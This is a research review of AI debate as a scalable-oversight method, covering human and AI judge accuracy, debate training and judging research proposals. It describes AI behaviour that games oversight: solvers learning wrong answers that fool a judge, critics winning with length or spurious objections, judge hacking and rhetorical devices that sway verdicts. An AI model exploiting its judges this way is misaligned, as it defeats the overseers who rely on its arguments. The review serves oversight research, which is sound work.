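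Many of the debate experiments between 2022 and 2024 used reading-comprehension questions about long texts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two turns of debate between people did not significantly improve the accuracy of human judges. Michael and colleagues (2023) reported that debate worked with strong human debaters who could read a text hidden from the judge, but not with GPT-4 as the debater.

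In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger AI models helped both people and weaker models answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Another 2024 study, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, included tasks without a hidden text. On those tasks, AI judges that read a debate did not consistently do better than judges that answered the question directly.

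Debate is easier for the honest side when a text is hidden from the judge, because that side can quote the passage that settles the question. Debate may therefore help mainly by giving judges facts they lack. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also favours this explanation.

### Lay judges and claims about technology

Carro, Mester and colleagues published that paper in October 2026. It tested debate on 507 lay participants, without a hidden text. The claims were about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes.

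Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research into them and later decided they were not viable. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two specific statements over three rounds, using up to 100 words each time, and the participant chose again. In the consultancy group, a single copy argued for one statement, which could be true or false, and the participant could ask it questions.

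| What participants did | People | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 80 | 51% | 49% | – |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41% | 58% | – |
| Read a debate, then answered about a related claim | 89 | 51% | 58% | – |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 | 52% | 63% | 62% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 105 | 50% | 54% | 57% |

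The rise from 41% to 58% was statistically significant. Part of it may be regression to the mean, since 41% is worse than guessing. But participants were also more likely to switch if they began with the wrong answer (19 of 54, or 35%) than if they began with the right one (4 of 38, or 11%). Consultancy moved people about equally in both directions, correcting 16 of the 39 who began with the wrong answer and misleading 18 of the 41 who began with the right one. It also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

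A final accuracy of 58% among 92 people is too close to 50% to rule out guessing. The two discussion groups also answered after reading a debate and before talking to anyone, so those answers can be combined with the first 92 people's. Among all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, give or take about five points. Debate probably helped, but these judges still got about two in five claims wrong.

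The paper's best result, 65%, came from voting. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put participants who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three. A simple majority was right in 62.5% of groups, up from 43% before the debate. Weighting each vote by the participant's stated confidence raised this to 65.3%, or two more groups. Averaging should produce most of the advantage over single judges, because the majority of three independent people who are each right 59% of the time will be right about 63% of the time. Talking for three to ten minutes added nothing, much as discussion between reviewers did not make separate grant panels agree.

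After a debate, more confident participants were somewhat more likely to be right. Of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more, 75% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in that analysis. Only about 28% of participants were that confident, so a supervisor who relied on them would need another way to settle the remaining questions.

### What judges believed beforehand

The researchers wrote each false specific statement to fit the false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will doubt that the United States banned them. Among the 92 people who only read a debate, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% for those with the correct general belief and from 20% to 44% for those with the false one. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own.

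These participants knew little about the topics, so their beliefs were probably weak. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people held firmer views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Each person judged several claims, making 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions in total. The AI model GPT-4o argued from relevant sources, and the judges could ask questions.

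Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after debate and fell from 61% to 60% after consultancy. People with mainstream views gained 7 points from debate and lost about 7 from consultancy. Sceptics gained 7 points from debate and 5 from consultancy, a difference that was not statistically significant.

People's confidence also matched their accuracy more closely after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and what was true, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so people did only slightly better than that after debate, and worse after consultancy.

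Consultancy was easy to beat because the researchers made the consultant argue for the false answer about half the time. In the COVID-19 study, participants reached the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when the consultant argued against it. At those rates, a consultant who argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time would have done better than debate. The experiments therefore support choosing debate over an adviser who is right about half the time, but not necessarily over a fairly reliable one.

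### AI judges and panels

People are too slow to judge every debate in training, so an AI judge would have to decide most of them. Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger models' training data probably already included many of the facts, so the debates added little new information.

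The researchers also told some AI judges to start from a general belief that was either true or false. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60%, but it pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given. Claude's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when that belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false.

In another test, AI judges discussed the debate in panels of three or seven, split as evenly as possible between true and false starting beliefs. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave in to the majority more often than judges in a mistaken minority.

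| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Mistaken minority judges who changed to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

This could mean that false positions were more persuasive, which would count against the central claim of debate. But the models may have followed the instruction to hold a false belief more firmly than the instruction to hold a true one. In one test that accounted for the judges' confidence, the gap could also have been due to chance. Mixed panels reversed the pattern, and did so clearly with seven judges. Their members also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not come from using different models. Requiring a panel of three copies of the same model to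 agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. These results don't show how human minorities would behave.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used AI judges to decide whether another model's answer deserved a reward. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also describe Engels and colleagues' 2025 comparison of four supervision games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

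Debaters may also argue differently when they do not believe what they are saying. An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), recorded four models' views on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, then had the models debate both sides before an AI judge. Models won more often when they defended their own view, which fits the idea that lying is harder, but a second AI judge rated their arguments for the opposite view as better written. Speaking second was also a clear advantage. Because the questions had no right answers, the study could measure persuasion but not accuracy.

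### Training with debate

A model trained through debate has many chances to discover what fools its judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this training on competition-style maths problems. One copy of a Gemini model wrote a solution, another copy criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of eight judgments in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

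Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed high. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. Sustaining accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

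This worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. In a similar experiment in 2026, Wells and colleagues found that solvers became more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections. Lies may be easy to refute in theory, but a critic can also easily win against a true answer if the judge is impressed by length.

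### Debates about research ideas

The most direct test for choosing research would be to have people judge AI arguments about competing proposals, then compare their choices with what the projects produced. Two recent studies each did part of this. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), three people compared pairs of AI-written research proposals. A majority reached a clear preference on 39 of 60 pairs, and an AI judge agreed with 34 of those preferences. The study measured this agreement but did not test whether the preferred experiments would have worked. Wen and colleagues did check outcomes. Their trained system picked the better of two ideas 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects, but it made its predictions without a debate.

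Google's Co-Scientist uses debate to choose among research ideas, with an AI model as the judge. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a system of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and enter them in a tournament. A ranking agent compares two hypotheses at a time. For the leading ones, it simulates a debate of several turns between scientists and then names a winner. Each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200, a score borrowed from chess that rises with wins and falls with losses. In the usual version of Elo, the expected share of wins for A against B is

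1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

so a hypothesis rated 1400 should beat one rated 1200 about 76% of the time.

The system's ratings of its hypotheses rose the longer it worked on a problem, across 203 research goals. Because the system awards the ratings itself, the rise could mean that the hypotheses improved or that they came to fit its own judging criteria better. Gottweis and colleagues therefore checked the ratings against GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right for 78.4% of the questions. Simulated debate also picked the better of two highly rated answers more accurately than a simple comparison did, and was less affected by the order of the answers.

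A harder test required the system to rediscover the hypotheses of 200 biology papers without seeing them. The papers had appeared after the model's training data ended. The system's ordinary reviews barely distinguished correct hypotheses from incorrect ones (AUC 0.52), and adding lessons from earlier reviews and debates raised the AUC to 0.60. This suggests that success on exam questions may not carry over to research hypotheses, although the test measured the reviews rather than the tournament ranking.

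Experts also compared untested proposals from Co-Scientist and three other AI models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, but at 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4, it was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ordering.

Some of the system's highly ranked ideas were tested in the laboratory. In one test, cancer specialists chose five drugs from its 30 top-ranked candidates for treating leukaemia, and three of them inhibited cancer cells. In another, two of three highly ranked treatment targets for liver scarring led to effective drugs in miniature livers grown from human cells. But these tests can't show whether highly ranked candidates were better than low-ranked ones, because no low-ranked ones were tested, and experts had made the final choice. The ranking had one striking success, when the system's top hypothesis about how certain genes spread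 between bacteria matched a discovery that other scientists had made but not yet published.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, warns that such a tournament can favour hypotheses that persuade the judge over those that are true. More rounds of debate would not fix this if the same judge decided them all.

Most tests of AI debate use questions with known answers, because researchers need the answers to score the judges. An honest debater can then point to a passage, a published result or a faulty calculation. When the debate is about how research will turn out, the evidence that would settle it may not exist until someone has done the research.

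## What the record implies for a judge choosing research directions

A person who judges AI debates about which research to pursue may predict impact no better than reviewers do, with a correlation of 0.1 or 0.2. Whether that is good enough depends on how many choices the judge makes and how important each one is.

### From a correlation to a decision

When scores and outcomes correlate at r, the bell-curve formula 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π gives a judge's chance of picking the better of two projects. The judge is right when the gap between the two scores has the same sign as the gap between the two outcomes, and these gaps also correlate at r.

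A judge who picks the best-scored tenth of a large pool can expect a larger gain. Those projects' scores average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and their outcomes average r times that.

| Correlation | Right about the better of two projects | Gain from choosing the top tenth, in standard deviations of outcome | Known results needed to tell the judge from a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.18 | 1,900 choices |
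| 0.2 | 56% | 0.35 | 480 choices |
| 0.4 | 63% | 0.70 | 110 choices |

A gain of 0.35 standard deviations would move a project from the 50th percentile to the 64th. At the same correlation of 0.2, the chosen tenth would contain about 22% of the projects that end up in the top 1%, compared with 10% under a lottery.

Research outcomes are highly skewed, which can make a weakly predictive review score more valuable than it would be if outcomes followed a bell curve. Citations to NIH grants have a standard deviation about twice their mean. If the logarithm of citations follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.2 with review scores, the best-scored tenth of projects will average about 50% more citations than a random tenth.

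A small edge also adds up over many choices. At r = 0.2, after ten choices between two projects, the chosen projects will together outperform the rejected ones about 70% of the time, and after 100 choices about 95%. A funder that makes hundreds of awards can therefore do well with a judge who is only slightly better than chance on each one. An AI developer that has to commit to one safety strategy has only a 56% chance of picking the better of two.

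The last column of the table shows how many choices between two projects are needed to distinguish a judge's skill from guessing, using a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a difference. At r = 0.2, the test needs about 480 choices. A choice counts only if someone carries out both projects, so that means about 960 projects. Participants in Si and colleagues' study averaged 103 hours per project, and at that rate the test would take about 50 years of full-time work. A judge is therefore unlikely to learn from experience whether their judgment of research is any good.

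### What more judges can add

Averaging the scores of several judges improves prediction, but only up to a limit. If one judge's score has a reliability of 0.29, as the 2014 NeurIPS experiment implied, a single judge's correlation of 0.20 with outcomes would rise to 0.28 with three judges and 0.33 with ten. No number of judges could raise it above 0.37, because averaging can multiply the correlation by at most 1.86 (one divided by the square root of 0.29). At that limit, the judges would choose correctly between two projects 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a single judge.

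Even this is too optimistic for most published correlations, because they already describe the average of several reviewers' scores. If 0.20 is the correlation for an average of three reviewers, adding more reviewers could raise it to at most 0.27.

### How training could exploit a judge's errors

The side the judge finds more convincing wins the debate. If convincingness correlates with a project's real value at 0.2, value accounts for only 4% of the variation in how convincing the arguments are. Training rewards a debater for winning by any means, so the debater has much more room to gain from the other 96%. If training doubles the total variation in the judge's impressions by adding variation unrelated to value, the correlation falls from 0.20 to 0.14.

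Two equally skilled debaters might cancel out each other's rhetoric, but not an error that judges share, because it favours the same answer whoever defends it. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' experiment overrated AI-written ideas before anyone had tried them. A debater defending such an idea only has to preserve the judge's favourable first impression, while an honest opponent has to overturn it.

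The problem gets worse if the AI systems also choose what to propose. An agent could draft 1,000 proposals and submit the one the judge would like best. That proposal would look about 3.2 standard deviations better than average, but at r = 0.2 it would be only about 0.65 better. For research by AI systems in general, Bowkis and colleagues expect optimisation to concentrate mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Using AI judges would not obviously solve this problem. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a language model without a reference answer cannot reliably judge whether an answer is correct.

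Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can sway human judges even when an opponent can reply. They had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four devices: logical fallacies, professional jargon, sheer length, or anchoring the judge on early information. Then 369 people each judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the culprit.

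The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, though none was statistically significant alone. The 8.6-point shift is larger than the 6.4-point advantage that a judge with r = 0.2 has over a coin flip. If a device worked equally well in debates about research, and only the advocate of the worse project used it, that judge would be right less than half the time.

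Ordinary rhetoric is probably weaker than this, because Liu and colleagues kept only the debates in which the device swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. That selection makes the result less typical of debates in general but more typical of training, which also keeps whatever works. However, the debaters used the devices because they were told to, and the study does not show that training would teach them to do so.

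Two of the study's other findings are harder to interpret. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the gap could also arise if two stories were easy and two were hard. People who correctly named the side using a device were less likely to have sided with it (48% versus 63%). But they answered that question after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased simply because they had rejected it.

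### What the theory of debate assumes about judges

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raises the possibility that debaters will find a "bug" in the human judge and leaves open how badly debate fails when the judge is imperfect. Later theorists have tried to state how much error debate can tolerate.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system doing research inside the company is safe. Debate training is supposed to make the system answer correctly nearly all the time, which requires the systematic error in human judgments to stay below some limit. Buhl and colleagues worry less about random errors, which they expect to average out during training. That is reasonable when thousands of verdicts shape one system, but a person who uses a single debate to choose a research direction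 has no other verdicts to average out the random error.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgments to be among the hardest parts of the argument to secure. They leave out questions that involve value judgments and limit the system to AI research, where they expect people to have less systematic bias. But the system's tasks include helping developers prioritise research directions, and they concede that research taste may be hard to defend by step-by-step argument.

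The evidence on AI research gives little reason to expect less bias there. The sketch concerns tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. Si and colleagues' projects took about 13 working days each, which makes their study the closest available test. Reviewers' scores before and after the work correlated at 0.02, and the first reviewers shared an error in favour of AI-written ideas. The sample was too small to rule out a correlation of 0.3, but a shared error is the most serious kind of problem for the safety argument. The sketch also relies on continued training after release, but this would not remove the error, because the rewards would come from the same kind of debate.

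*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a rule for debates in which judges make some systematic errors and nobody knows where. It assumes the judge is wrong on at most a small share, ε, of questions. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may replace the judge's answers with any he likes on up to a share ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that would survive that many errors wherever they fell.

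If Alice's case for a project depends on one judgment, such as whether other researchers will adopt its method, Bob can win by replacing that answer. If she has three separate arguments, each sufficient on its own, he has to use up his allowance on all three.

At r = 0.2, a person asked which of two projects will turn out better is wrong on 44% of pairs. The rule can't make up for an error rate that high, because hardly any argument could hold up if Bob were free to replace that many answers. The debate would have to use only narrower questions that people rarely get wrong.

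Even a low error rate may not last once debaters have trained, because debaters influence which questions reach the judge. A person who is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong on most of the strange ones a trained debater steers towards. The post accepts that this is unsolved. It is also unclear how to measure ε where there are no known answers. One suggestion in the discussion under the post is to raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it slightly, but that would set ε by how useful the system is rather than by how often people are wrong.

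According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. They call exploiting such errors judge hacking and suggest diverse juries as a possible remedy. They also argue that a debate has to withstand the worst claims a debater could steer it towards, whereas experiments with assigned positions test only typical claims. A diverse jury helps only if its members have different biases. At the medical school that Boudreau and colleagues studied, both specialists and outsiders gave the most novel proposals lower scores, so mixing the two groups would not have removed the penalty for novelty.

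### Reasons to expect better from AI debate

Grant panels spend only minutes discussing each proposal, and nobody has the job of arguing against it. A debate could give the judge hours to consider each proposal and an opponent who gains from exposing its weaknesses.

Giving reviewers more time has not helped much by itself. Longer panel discussions changed scores only slightly more than short ones did, and Norwegian reviewers who had to examine applications in depth agreed with each other only slightly more than other reviewers did.

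Organised opposition gives more reason for hope, because grant and journal review has never really used it. Conference authors reply to reviewers, but no rival is rewarded for showing that the reply is wrong. Kenton and colleagues found that, in training on maths problems, a solver learned to fool a weaker judge sooner than a stronger one, and that an extra round of debate made up for the judge's weakness. An opponent can probably expose many flaws that a hurried reviewer would miss, but it cannot supply the result of an experiment nobody has run.

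The judge also has to recognise a good objection. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, examined 24 debates in which their strongest AI judge reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. The other twelve were about general knowledge. In six of these, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient interpretation. "Which direction is more promising?" is at least as ambiguous, since it doesn't specify the period, purpose or cost.

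A second reason for optimism is that the judge may not have to answer the broad question. UK AISI, the institute behind the post on systematic errors, says such methods aim to reduce hard problems to easier ones where people are reliable. An opponent could have pointed out the missing dataset behind one of the AI-written ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment, and a judge could have confirmed it in minutes. Judges can also check whether someone has already tried a method, or whether an experiment is large enough to detect the effect in question.

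How much this helps depends on how much of a project's success such facts determine. If checkable facts account for 10% of the variation in outcomes, a judge who gets them all right can reach a correlation of 0.32 with outcomes (the square root of 0.1) and will pick the better of two projects 60% of the time. That would be a real improvement on 56%, but still far from reliable.

Breaking a question into smaller ones also works only if the conclusion does not depend on too many of the smaller answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) measures this dependence by fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which is roughly the number of separate ways that changing some of the smaller answers would overturn the conclusion. The proposed debate catches a debater's wrong answer to the main question with probability ρ^(−d), where d is the number of levels in the breakdown. With five levels, that probability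 is about 40% when ρ is 1.2 and about 0.4% when ρ is 3.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a debate in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how probable each one is. The method is meant to stop a debater from winning with an argument so tangled that neither side can find the flaw. Buhl and colleagues explain that it gives an answer only when small changes in the probabilities would not change the conclusion.

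Forecasts about research often fail to meet that condition. Suppose a project succeeds only if all six of its steps work. If each step independently has an 85% chance of working, the project has a 38% chance of success. If each has a 90% chance, the project has a 53% chance. No judge can reliably tell 85% from 90% for a step nobody has tried. The debate would then return no answer, which is safe but doesn't settle which direction to choose. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing forms of debate have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another, and the evidence about a research direction is often interdependent.

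AI debaters may also be better than human applicants at predicting which ideas will work. Wen and colleagues' trained system picked the better of two unpublished ideas 63.6% of the time. Under the bell-curve formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41, twice the usual figure for reviewers. However, the system was predicting which method would score higher on tests, not which would have more influence. Predictive skill matters for debate because, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic improved verdicts only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

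If the AI knows more, however, a debate may not be the best way to use its knowledge. People could ask a system like Wen and colleagues' for a numerical forecast, check the system's accuracy on past projects and weight its forecast accordingly. In a debate, the decision depends on a judge who may not recognise what the AI knows. Also, when the two debaters are copies of one model, as they often are, neither can point out a mistake that both make.

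### Where grant review is a poor guide

Most of the evidence is about how well reviewers' scores predict citations, but an AI developer choosing safety research cares about the research's real value. Judging reviewers by citations could make them look worse than they are. If citations correlate with real value at 0.5, and the errors in citations as a measure of value are unrelated to the errors in reviewers' scores, then a correlation of 0.2 between scores and citations implies a correlation of 0.4 between scores and value. But if reviewers share the citing scientists' taste for striking results, the correlation between scores and value could be below 0.2. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

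Grant studies also mostly cover proposals that had already passed an earlier screening. A judge faced with raw output from AI agents might see a much wider range of quality, which would make the task easier. By the formula for restriction of range, a correlation of 0.20 rises to 0.38 if the scores are twice as spread out. If AI systems filter the ideas first and show the judge only the finalists, the range could be narrower and the task harder. With half the spread, the correlation falls to 0.10.

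The third difference is who is trying to persuade the judge. Grant applicants also write to win, but a scientist who applies twice a year for 30 years gets only 60 decisions to learn from, many of them with little explanation. An AI system in training can get that many verdicts in minutes and adjust to all of them. Applicants also have colleagues who will notice if they exaggerate. The correlations from grant review therefore come from judges under much weaker pressure than a trained debater could apply, which is the main reason they could be too high for AI debate. They could also be too low, mainly because the judge may hear from an honest, well-informed opponent.

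### Tasks a human judge could take on

Finding flaws is the best-supported use of debate about research, because the judge can check an objection without predicting the project's impact. An AI critic with an incentive to find errors might catch more of the faulty proofs that a single NeurIPS committee can miss. The judge would rule on each objection separately, which would limit the harm from a critic that learns to win with length or false objections, as critics did in two training experiments. Such a critic could still waste the judge's time.

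A judge can also screen out weak projects, if the screening is light. If scores correlate with impact at r = 0.2, dropping the worst-scored tenth of projects would remove about 17% of those that would end up in the bottom tenth for impact and only 5% of those in the top tenth. Dropping the worst-scored half would remove 36% of the top tenth. Rejecting projects for specific, checked flaws should work better than rejecting them for low scores.

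When the remaining options look close, the debaters could propose the cheapest experiment on which their predictions differ. Each would write down the result it expected, and the judge would wait for the outcome before deciding. The experts in *SciPredict* had a good sense of which outcomes they could predict, so a judge could decide the disputes that seem predictable and have the others tested. Irving and colleagues also let both debaters argue for the same answer. Two debaters comparing close projects could therefore both say that nobody can yet tell which is better, if the rules reward them for saying so.

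A judge's preference for one research direction over another is weak evidence that it is better. If two directions otherwise seem equally promising, and a judge whose ratings correlate with impact at r = 0.2 prefers the first, the first has a 56% chance of being better. That may justify giving it somewhat more money, but it is a poor reason to abandon the other. A unanimous panel deserves more weight than a single judge only to the extent that its members tend to make different mistakes.

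Using such verdicts to train the agents that propose research would be riskier still, since every round of training would reward whatever the judges wrongly find convincing. Rewarding agents for the results of completed projects would be safer, and AI agents may produce those results quickly enough to make this practical. Buhl and colleagues imagine agents that do one or two weeks of human work in 12 hours. At that speed, 20 teams of agents working in parallel could finish the 960 projects needed to test a judge in 24 days. The test would need to include projects the judge had rejected and use a measure of success available soon after each project ends.
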